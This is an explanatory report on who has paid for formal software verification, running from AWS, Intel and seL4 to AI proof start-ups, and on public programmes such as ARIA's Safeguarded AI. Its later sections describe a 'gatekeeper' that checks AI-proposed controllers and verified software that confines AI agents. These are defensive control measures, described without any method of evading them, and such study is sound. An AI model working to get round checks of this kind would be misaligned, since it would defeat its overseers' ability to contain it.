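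Smaller pieces of the project were more successful because developers could swap them in without changing the rest of their software. Firefox began using Everest's verified cryptography in 2017, and the Linux kernel and the Python language later adopted parts of it. Microsoft put a verified parser into Hyper-V to check incoming network messages. Germany's Verisoft XT project had failed to verify Hyper-V in full, so Microsoft ended up paying to verify one small part that attackers could reach easily.

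### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has used a wider range of methods than any other company described here. Its engineers started in 2011 with TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. They write a model of a design, and a model checker searches the possible orders of events for errors. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes three bugs found this way in the design of the DynamoDB database, including one that took 35 steps to appear. Engineers could get useful results after two to three weeks of learning. But TLA+ checks only the design, so programmers can still make mistakes when they turn it into code.

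Zelkova, a later tool, deals with a question from AWS's customers: can strangers read my data? Each customer writes an access policy, and the exceptions in it can interact in unexpected ways. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula P(r), which is true if the policy allows request r. It writes a second formula, S(r), for the requests that should be allowed, and asks a solver to find a request for which:

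P(r) and not S(r)

The customer gets a warning if there is such a request; otherwise, the policy is at least as strict as intended. Neha Rungta of AWS gave the volume of these checks in the title of a 2022 paper, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. Zelkova uses the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5. Stanford and the University of Iowa developed cvc5 partly with public grants.

AWS has also proved code correct. Over four years, it rewrote the program that decides, a billion times a second, whether to allow a request to its services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2024) describes how the team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the new program met its specification. AWS deployed it in 2024, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. The project is probably the closest private counterpart to seL4, though the proof does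 not cover the final translation into Java.

Verification also helped AWS speed up its cryptography. Its engineers wrote arithmetic routines directly in processor instructions, which makes the code fast but risky, and proved them correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. The company reports that these routines made RSA, a common method for digital signatures, 33% to 94% faster on one of its chips, depending on key length. John Harrison began HOL Light in university research, then worked on floating-point proofs at Intel before joining AWS.

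AWS uses a cheaper method for Cedar, a language it released in 2023 for writing access rules. Engineers prove properties of a Lean model, then run millions of random tests comparing it with the production code. By 2024 the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and the tests another 21, which suggests that most of the practical benefit came from having a precise model to test against.

The figures for these gains come from AWS, which has not published what the work cost. But AWS has expanded its use of formal methods for more than a decade, so its managers evidently think the benefits are worth the expense.

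### Infer and Fiat Cryptography

Facebook bought the London start-up Monoidics in 2013 and turned its static analyser into Infer, which looks for memory errors and similar bugs. The theory behind Infer, separation logic, came largely from university research. Infer misses some bugs, so a clean report is not a proof. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers fixed almost none of the bugs they received in a separate list, but about 70% of those Infer reported as comments on new code during review.

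Google spent even less. Researchers at MIT built Fiat Cryptography, which generates fast arithmetic code together with a proof in Rocq, and Google started using the code in Chrome in 2018. Public money had supported some of this research through MIT's part of the DeepSpec project.

### Where the tools came from

| Company's work | From company laboratories | From public or university research |
|---|---|---|
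| Intel's arithmetic proofs | Forte | Voss, binary decision diagrams |
| Static Driver Verifier | SLAM, Z3 | Modelling programs by conditions |
| AWS designs | TLA+ and its model checker | Temporal logic |
| Zelkova | Z3 | cvc5 |
| AWS authorization and Cedar | Dafny, Lean | Much of the underlying logic |
| AWS cryptography | Proofs of its own code | HOL Light |
| Infer | The industrial version | Separation logic |
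| Chrome's arithmetic code | Integration into Google's library | Fiat Cryptography, Rocq |

Companies therefore did much more than adopt verification tools. Leslie Lamport developed TLA+ at a research laboratory of Digital Equipment Corporation, which also cancelled the VAX security kernel. De Moura started Lean, whose logic is close to Rocq's, at Microsoft Research in 2013. Even these inventors had earlier links to public money. Lamport, for example, had worked on NASA's SIFT computer at SRI.

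A company laboratory paid for ten years to develop Lean, a new proof assistant. In 2023 development moved to a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, with money from the Simons and Sloan foundations and the philanthropist Richard Merkin, while de Moura joined AWS. Donors thus took over much of the cost of improving Lean for users outside the company.

### The AI companies of 2025 and 2026

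Investors then began paying for AI systems that write proofs. Harmonic and Axiom Math both started with mathematics. Harmonic had raised $295 million by November 2025, and Axiom Math raised $64 million in its first round that autumn. Theorem, which focuses on software, raised $6 million.

In October 2026 the start-up &Truth announced a first funding round of $70 million (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). A month later Sequent raised $2.2 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn's investment firm (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Together these rounds come to about $437 million, more than four times the cost of HACMS.

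The comparison overstates the private contribution, since much of this money was for proving mathematical theorems and the companies have not spent it all. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggested that some mathematics start-ups were seeking publicity first and would sell software checking in 2026. That prediction has partly come true. Keles reports that Harmonic now verifies C programs and hardware designs, and Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used Harmonic's prover on cryptographic code already in production (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026).

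The new companies also draw on public research. &Truth builds on Lean, and its founders include Clark Barrett of Stanford, one of the researchers behind cvc5, and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. Jason Gross, a founder of Theorem, worked on Fiat Cryptography at MIT. It is too early to know whether customers will keep these companies going after the investors' money runs out.

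### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Theorem was Anthropic's partner in the October 2026 project on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic expressed the expected results of 239 of these tests as statements about every input below a size limit. Its AI model Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In simplified form, each proof shows:

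for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally on x

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). This guarantee is useful because memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a program. But it is much weaker than seL4's correctness proof, because it does not show that a program gives the right answers. A faulty image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still pass, unless an assertion checked the picture.

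| | The 123 libraries | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Property proved | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | The code does what its full specification says |
| Wrong answers ruled out | Only where an assertion checks for them | Yes, for everything in the specification |
| Further security proofs | None in general | Integrity and confidentiality, on some processors |
| Scope | 239 test programs | The kernel's C code, except start-up code |
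| Level of the proof | Compiled code | C code, and compiled code on some processors |
| Main assumptions | Models of the processor and of Linux, one thread, fixed memory | Hardware, assembly code, start-up code |

The library proofs are stronger in one respect, because they apply to the compiled program and so do not depend on the compiler being correct. But they cover only programs built for RISC-V processors, and most people run these libraries on other chips. Keles adds that the models of the processor and of Linux are large and need checking too. He argues that people should say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

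Accounts of the proofs' total size differ. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives 180 million lines of Rocq, about 600,000 for each program, while Keles gives a billion. The lower total fits the per-program figure better, since 239 programs at 600,000 lines each would come to 143 million.

Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. For one library, zlib, it also proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its compression format. This is closer to the kind of theorem proved for seL4, and it suggests that the other proofs are weak partly because the libraries lack specifications. The fuzz tests provided 239 statements to prove with almost no effort, but stronger proofs would require somebody to write down what each library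 is supposed to do.

Google DeepMind attempted to prove a deeper property in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing a phone's current keys does not expose earlier messages. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's C code.

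The security firms Zellic and V12 also paid for their own research on proofs about compiled programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes their work on programs for x86 processors, which are found in most servers and PCs.

### When companies have paid

Companies have paid most readily when a mistake was expensive and hard to reverse. Intel could not correct the division table in its customers' chips with an update, the way Microsoft could repair Hyper-V.

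Heavy reuse also helped make verification worth paying for. AWS spread the cost of four years' work over a billion decisions a second, and at that volume a faster program also saves a lot of computing. Intel carried its specifications and proof methods from one processor to the next. A company writing software for a single customer has neither that volume nor a series of products in which to reuse the work.

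Companies could benefit from verification more easily when they controlled the whole system. Intel's engineers could replace tests with proofs because the company designed the chip, chose the tests and decided when the chip was ready. AWS could replace its authorization program without asking anyone else to change their software. The miTLS researchers had to persuade other developers to switch, and mostly failed.

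Where these conditions were weaker, companies usually paid only for cheap automation. Zelkova's customers never see a proof, and Infer's users only read comments on their code. AI could extend such automation to deeper properties. But Anthropic and Google had another reason to pay for their 2026 projects, because the projects advertised what their models could do.

None of this would have helped seL4 much in 2004, when it had no product to protect, its tools did not exist, and nobody knew whether the proof was possible. Companies sometimes paid for work that uncertain, but mainly in laboratories such as Digital's and Microsoft's, where researchers could spend years on an idea without a product. This was a private form of block funding that only companies with large, steady profits could afford.

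## Does the market underfund verification?

Companies have paid for proofs when they could keep most of the benefit. Economists have long argued that in other cases markets will spend too little, for three separate reasons: knowledge is hard to sell, buyers often can't see quality, and sellers don't pay for most of the harm their defects cause.

### Proofs and tools as public goods

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Free proof assistants such as Rocq and open-source components such as seL4 fit this definition. Intel's proofs about its own chips do not, because Intel alone sells those chips.

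The economist Richard Nelson made the general case for public support of basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he still held that such research mainly helps people make later inventions that nobody can predict, and that the results should therefore be free to use. One point had not fully held up, because inventors can sometimes patent basic research. NICTA's exclusive licence of seL4 to OK Labs had an effect similar to a patent's, since it gave the kernel to one company that hardly tried to sell it.

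Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives three reasons why companies underinvest in research:

- Research is risky, and nobody will insure a company against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed.
- An inventor cannot collect payment from everyone who benefits. If tests show that a metal resists heat, other inventors will try related metals, and no patent law could work out what each of them owes.
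- Information costs almost nothing to copy, so people make the most use of it when it is free. But a price of zero gives the inventor nothing.

The second problem is severe in verification because the delays are long. The theory behind Astrée was more than 25 years old when the tool first analysed an Airbus program, so a 20-year patent on it would have expired.

Arrow concludes that the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" should finance research. Universities and donors fit that description, so Arrow is not arguing that the state must pay for everything. He adds that a large company with many small projects can insure itself, which helps explain why the riskiest private work on verification happened in laboratories like Microsoft's.

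### Why buyers don't pay extra

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the security researcher Ross Anderson, applies the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to software. In Anderson's version, a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which but buyers do not, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

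Test results do little to help a buyer tell good software from bad. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which do not follow from the other numbers. The corrected figures make the point stronger.)

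A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, and a buyer can rerun the checker without trusting the seller. In principle this solves the used-car problem, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but the buyer also has to understand the theorem, which is slow work even for experts. An independent evaluator could study the theorem on behalf of many buyers, but Anderson notes that under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator, and so has a reason to look for a lenient one. The government did the Orange Book evaluations itself and relied on the results.

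Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security products know as little about quality as buyers do. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security measures equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely among them. The survey shows that buyers are poorly informed, but not that sellers are. If the objection is right, a proof is also useful to the seller, as it was to the seL4 team.

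Buyers may also care more about other things than verification. Anderson argues that software markets often reward the first company to attract many users, so shipping early and fixing the product later can be rational. A company that delays its launch by a year to finish a proof could lose the market to a worse product.

### Who pays for the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *Information Security Economics* describes a proposal from 2000 to treat insecure computers like air pollution, with tradable vulnerability credits similar to carbon credits.

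Cash machines are better evidence that it matters who bears the loss. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Making a company pay for failures thus gave it a reason to spend money well, but that doesn't always mean buying a proof.

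### An example with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, a company sells a program to 10,000 businesses. Over the program's life, its defects will cost each business $600, or $6 million in total. A proof would prevent these losses and also save the company $1 million on support and repairs. The customers cannot judge the proof, so they will not pay extra for it.

If the proof costs C, including the specification, then:

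- the company gains only if C < $1 million;
- society gains if C < $1 million + $6 million = $7 million.

If the proof costs between $1 million and $7 million, the company will refuse to pay for it even though it is worth the cost. The next table shows the results for different costs, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Specification | Proof | Total cost | Company's gain | Society's gain |
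|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.1 |

Nobody should fund the project at a cost of $9 million. But if better tools cut the cost to $4 million, a subsidy of just over $3 million would make it worthwhile for everyone. Cheaper proofs can therefore create new reasons for public funding as well as remove old ones.

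In the third row, AI cuts the cost of the proof itself by almost 90%. The company still refuses to fund verification because the specification alone costs more than its expected savings, but the necessary subsidy is much smaller. The company pays for the whole job only once the specification gets cheaper too. AI could also help attackers find more defects, which would raise the customers' losses and widen the range in which society gains from verification but the company does not.

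The number of customers also matters. A business that stands to lose $600 will not negotiate over a proof, but a single customer facing the whole $6 million loss would pay $4 million to avoid it. RATP was in roughly that position.

### Does public money displace private money?

If a company would have paid anyway, a subsidy only saves it money. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results, mostly from the United States, on whether public money for research and development (R&D) replaces private money. In 11 of them, it did overall.

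| Level of the study | Results reviewed | Public money replaced private money |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or parts of companies | 19 | 9 |
| Industries or whole countries | 14 | 2 |

David and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion from this count, because the studies covered very different programmes. They also give two reasons why the studies of whole industries may look too favourable. A promising technology attracts public and private money at the same time, even if neither causes the other. Public spending can also push up researchers' pay, so companies spend more without getting more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found that US government spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers.

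Later work is only a little more encouraging. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016) combined many studies and rejected the idea that subsidies displace private spending, but found no sign that they add much to it. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40 to 45% of published estimates show either displacement or no extra private research. Some programmes can do much better. In *Crowding in or Crowding Out?*, a study of a Czech scheme, each unit of subsidy to small and medium-sized companies was associated with about 2.5 units of additional R&D spending.

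These studies mostly concern subsidies to companies, while public institutes did much of the work on CompCert and seL4. The closest comparison in the 1999 review is Toole's study of American drug research. When the stock of publicly funded basic research grew by 10%, drug companies' own research spending rose by about 5% after a delay of six to eight years. Drugs are easier to patent than proof methods, so the effect in verification may differ.

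Goolsbee's result is probably the most relevant warning for verification, where trained people have always been scarce. If a government doubled its spending in one year, much of the money could go to higher salaries for the same specialists. A programme that grew slowly and trained students would have less of this problem.

Displacement is most likely where a company has a lot to gain. Airbus is a plausible case, because it could have saved a great deal on testing even if it had paid for more of its analysis tools itself. It is much harder to identify a company that would have paid for the first decades of Rocq.

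### Perhaps the proofs were not worth the price

Low demand does not prove that the market has failed. Honeywell's customers, who would pay little extra for an A1 rating, may not have recognised good security, or they may have understood it and had better uses for the money.

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to look at companies that understood the methods and would themselves have suffered if their systems failed. Intel and RATP paid for proof, but Space Systems Finland did not adopt Event-B even after a subsidised trial. That is good evidence that some proofs cost too much for what they delivered, at least with the tools of the time. A subsidy based on the example above would have been a mistake if the losses prevented were $60 per customer instead of $600, and a government will rarely know which figure is right.

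Governments can also choose the wrong method, as the Orange Book's disputed definition of security suggests. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation described a similar risk in buying military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, and the Army Air Corps gave the winner a production contract. Later the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and reimbursed its costs. Companies therefore had a strong reason to overpromise, and the winner had no competitor once it was chosen.

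Arrow advised starting with many approaches and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. DARPA is doing something like this with the six teams in TRACTOR. It is harder with proof assistants, because people who learn one and build libraries for it become reluctant to switch.

### Liability

Governments can instead make vendors pay for the harm. If the law shifted half of the $6 million loss in the example to the company, its gain from the proof would rise from $1 million to $4 million. The company would then pay for any proof that cost less than $4 million, and no public official would have to choose the method.

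Europe's revised product liability directive only partly addresses this problem, because it covers harm to people, not companies. According to the European Parliament's summary, software now counts as a product, and the rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. In the example, all the losses are business losses, so the directive would not change the company's decision.

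The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product can still be liable, so it has a reason to want the software verified, but it would prefer that someone else pay for the verification.

Manufacturers can generally escape liability for a defect if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Cheap proofs might weaken this defence by providing a method for finding the defect. Courts will have to decide whether a company should have used that method.

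The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### Security rules and public purchasing

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for the design and production of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The full requirements take effect in December 2027 (Brombach, *CRA Reporting*,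 2026).

The Act makes failures more costly for vendors, and it may eventually produce better data on which products are insecure. But the reports go to public authorities, so customers may not see them, and manufacturers can meet the requirements without proving anything. The Act is therefore more likely to increase spending on testing and repairs than on proof. Aviation rules have done more for verification because they let proof replace tests that companies would otherwise have to pay for.

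Public purchasing can deal with hidden quality if the buyer has experts, and it also brings scattered users together. If public bodies made up half of the 10,000 customers in the example, they would gain $3 million between them from the proof. The company would need exactly that amount to break even on a proof costing $4 million, and the other customers would benefit for free. But most public buyers lack RATP's expertise and might pay extra for an impressive certificate backed by a weak theorem.

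Liability rules, certification and purchasing requirements would not have paid for the early research. A vendor facing a liability rule in 2004 could not have used a method that did not yet work, and a buyer could not have required a tool that nobody had built. Subsidies suit that stage better, but they do little to get the results used, which the other three can do later.

### How well the theory fits the cases

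If the theory is right, each payer should be either someone who bears the losses from failure and can keep the benefit of verification, or a public or charitable body. The entries below involve some judgement, especially about who could keep the benefit.

| Case | Who bore the cost of failure | Who paid | Could the payer capture the benefit? | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | RATP and passengers | RATP and other public bodies | Mostly | Yes |
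| Intel's arithmetic | Intel, after the 1994 recall | Intel | Yes | Yes |
| AWS authorization | AWS and its customers | AWS | Yes | Yes |
| HACMS | US military | DARPA | Only if the military adopted it | Yes |
| seL4 | Users of the kernel | At first, mainly the Australian government | No | Yes |
| CompCert | Makers and users of critical software | Mainly French public institutes | Only a little, through licences | Yes |
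| Astrée | Airbus, airlines and passengers | French institutes, the EU and Airbus | Airbus could | Partly |
| VAX security kernel | Mainly government users | Digital | Only through sales | Partly |
| Lean, 2013 to 2023 | Users of the proofs | Microsoft | Only a little | No |
| The 123 libraries | Users of the libraries | Anthropic | Mostly as publicity | No |

Astrée fits the theory only partly, because Airbus had enough at stake to pay for more of it. Digital's decision to cancel its kernel is what the theory predicts, but its long investment beforehand fits only if the company misjudged demand.

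Lean is the clearest exception, because Microsoft paid for it even though competitors could use it too. Microsoft may have wanted to attract researchers or keep up with new methods, and Anthropic gained publicity from the library proofs. Such benefits are real but hard to measure. If any of them can explain a private payment after the fact, no payment could count against the theory.

The theory also does little to predict when a payer will stop. Microsoft still had a reason to prevent driver crashes when it dropped its verifier, and Australia's reasons for funding seL4 as a public good were no weaker in 2021 than in 2004. Both decisions to stop depended more on what else the managers wanted to fund.

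## Public money for AI verification compared with the earlier programmes

Public funders now pay for AI-assisted verification of ordinary software and hardware, and for verification of AI itself. Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme initially focused mainly on verifying AI, but has since moved much of its effort to AI-assisted verification, partly because people can still prove very little about a large AI model.

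### What people can prove about a neural network

A neural network is a long series of sums and simple functions. Its numbers, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. The property researchers most often prove is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer.

Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels with brightness x and y:

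a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, x + y − 1)

score = 2a − b

It answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero. For an image with x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, the score is 0.9. Could someone change the answer by altering each pixel by up to 0.1? Intervals, which Astrée uses on flight software, are enough to settle this:

1. x lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and y between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. So a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and b between 0 and 0.3.
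3. The score is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the answer cannot change.

If each pixel can change by 0.2, the same steps give a score of at least −0.3, which proves nothing. The calculation combines the smallest a with the largest b, and no single image produces both. A better tool splits the problem in two:

- If x + y is at most 1, then b = 0 and the score is 2a, which is at least 0.2.
- If x + y is more than 1, the score is x − 3y + 1, which is at least 0.6 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.1.

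The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust after all. But each function like b, which may or may not be zero, can double the number of cases, so twenty of them can produce about a million.

An annual contest called VNN-COMP compares tools for this kind of problem. Its recent benchmarks range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The difficulty of a problem depends on how much of the input may change as well as on the size of the network.

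### Why nobody can specify a general-purpose model

The main obstacle is deciding what to prove, and faster tools would not remove it. Robustness is a convenient property to prove for images because a slightly darker stop sign is still a stop sign, but adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that should change the answer. A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhood of particular inputs and doesn't show that the original answer was right.

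A full specification for a general-purpose AI model would have to define the acceptable responses to every possible request. The seL4 team could specify a kernel because it accepts a short list of calls, each with a definite effect. A general-purpose model accepts any text, and whether its response is acceptable can depend on facts outside the conversation. The same instructions for opening a lock may help a burglar or a tenant who has lost a key. People also disagree about what an AI system should refuse to do, so knowing all the facts would not settle every case.

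An engineer might prove a narrower statement, such as that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using other software) can never write to files outside one folder. The proof is about the software around the model, and it can hold for any output the model produces. HACMS took the same approach when it left a helicopter's camera software unverified and proved properties of its isolation. Such isolation can keep an agent away from a bank account it has no reason to use, but it helps much less when the agent's job is to make payments, because somebody then has to specify which payments are right.

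### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a programme run by ARIA, the British public agency that also funds Donaldson's verification project. ARIA's chief executive, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*, is Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA. Safeguarded AI began before she joined ARIA. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", and ARIA published the original plan in early 2024.

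Dalrymple's idea was to put a "gatekeeper" between powerful AI and the world. For an electricity grid, it might work like this:

1. Experts write a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties.
2. They specify what counts as safe, for instance a limit on how much the AI may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI proposes a controller, which may itself be a neural network, and a certificate showing that it meets the specification.
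4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate and rejects the controller if the certificate is wrong.

A certificate can be much simpler than the controller. Suppose the grid's frequency is off by e, and the checker confirms that one step of control always reduces the error to at most 0.9e. Then the error after n steps is at most 0.9ⁿ × e, which shrinks towards zero, so nobody has to trace every possible future of the grid. But the guarantee holds only for the grid in the model, and a storm that the experts left out of the model could still cause a blackout.

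ARIA divided the work into tooling, machine learning and applications. It lists 22 theory projects under tooling, 15 of them still active, on how to describe uncertain systems mathematically. It also chose six teams to study social and legal questions, such as how to combine people's different views of acceptable risk. According to a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software platform and its user interfaces. These projects were to last 27 to 30 months, and ARIA could stop them after the first year.

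Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models.

### The machine-learning phase that ARIA dropped

The largest single award was to be £18 million for machine learning. In the first round, ARIA (2025) offered to fund up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, for three and a half months to write detailed proposals. The second round opened in June 2025 with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for one organisation to train models to do the gatekeeper's work in 2026 and 2027.

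Companies and universities could not hold the grant themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit body to do so. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, a plan for protecting the models from theft, and an explanation of how the organisation's mission would survive pressure to make a profit. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA abandoned the whole phase before the end of the year.

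ARIA gave three main reasons for its changes. General-purpose models had improved so quickly that giving them good tools made more sense than training specialised models. An international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. And ARIA now considers false its original hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI off the open market. It also cancelled the next round of applications in areas such as energy, but let existing projects finish.

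The first of these reasons is about technology, and the other two are about politics and business. Those two weaken the original plan even if its mathematics works, because a gatekeeper gives little protection against a dangerous model that anyone can use without going through it.

Cancelling the award also left ARIA without the intended maintainer of the tools on which it was about to spend more. Under the 2025 plan, the theory teams would hand over a complete modelling language in September 2026, the platform teams would finish their software about a year later, and the machine-learning organisation would then maintain the code.

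### The May 2026 plan

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple as director. The new plan, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tooling and keeps the original finishing date, the end of 2027. The main goal is now a free, open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to produce proofs.

Existing proof assistants store their work in text files, which suit human users. ARIA's platform is meant to store programs, specifications and proofs as structured data that agents can search and change directly. It would record a theorem only with a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy, and if two agents' changes conflicted, the platform would show which requirement the combined changes broke.

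Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. She also wants one framework to describe ordinary programs, random events, physical processes and neural networks, and is making a large bet that category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can provide it. The relational model took hold because companies built products on it for decades, whereas ARIA's programme has about a year left.

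The programme still covers some verification of AI, since the systems the toolkit describes may include neural networks. But its first demonstrations are mostly about the security of ordinary software.

### The cybersecurity projects

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build critical software components and use AI to prove their main security properties. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes the arrangements:

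| | Builders ("blue teams") | Attackers ("red team") |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Money for each | About £2.5–3.5 million | About £2–3 million |
| Work in each eight-week sprint | Six weeks to build and prove, one to review | One week of attacks |

Each builder is to have a team of two to four people and finish by the end of November 2027. The red team can watch the builders' work throughout, and no organisation can be both a builder and the red team. After each sprint, the builders choose a new target with ARIA's approval, so a team that falls behind advances in AI can catch up within two months.

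The design clearly draws on HACMS, which the call cites as evidence that the approach can succeed. But the HACMS builders had about 18 months between tests, and the attackers then had six weeks. One week is a weak test of a finished system. By the same calculation used for HACMS, if a red team would take 26 weeks on average to find a flaw, the system would pass a one-week test about 96% of the time. AI may make the attackers much faster. Repeated sprints also help if the software stays the same, but the plan is to keep moving to new targets.

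The budget also differs from all the earlier cases in its spending on computing. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average sprint. Eight sprints would fit into the 15 months from September 2026, for a total of up to £1.6 million per team. The seL4 and CompCert projects spent their money almost entirely on people.

ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, more than the call had planned for. The average award is £2.75 million, and computing could take more than half of it. The projects' targets range from software that confines AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Verifying the confining software is a form of verification of AI, though the proof is about that software rather than the agents. Most of the other work is AI-assisted verification.

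ARIA may make more awards in a second round. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline and 30 November as the date for telling applicants the result, but ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody.

ARIA justifies the expense by estimating that a robust defence against purely technical attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It reaches this figure by multiplying the estimated cost of all cyberattacks by the share, 30 to 40%, that don't depend on methods such as tricking employees. This is an upper limit on what verification could save, because it assumes that the defence stops every such attack worldwide. But one ten-thousandth of that benefit would still be £100 million a year, several times the cost of the projects.

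The British government is spending more on other kinds of defence. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government committed £130 million to AI cyber defence in October 2026, nearly six times the value of the eight projects.

### Other public and charitable money

DARPA began funding AI verification before ARIA did. It announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways of assuring vehicles that contain learned components. One system the programme studied was a Boeing neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The programme also helped pay for Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks case by case, as in the two-pixel example.

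DARPA's AI Quantified programme, from 2024, aims to find mathematical guarantees about when an AI model will perform well. This is verification of AI, although the guarantees are likely to be probabilistic. Exponentiating Mathematics, a DARPA programme from 2025, aims to build AI that breaks hard mathematical problems into smaller ones and proves them. Such AI could later help with proofs about software.

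DARPA has also paid for AI that repairs software without proving it correct. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and tried to fix them. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Finding and fixing individual flaws is easier to score than proving software correct, and suits a competition better.

In 2023 the NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for university research on AI systems that can be rigorously shown to be safe. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures shared the cost, so the money was only partly public. Some of the research concerns proof, and some relies on tests or monitoring.

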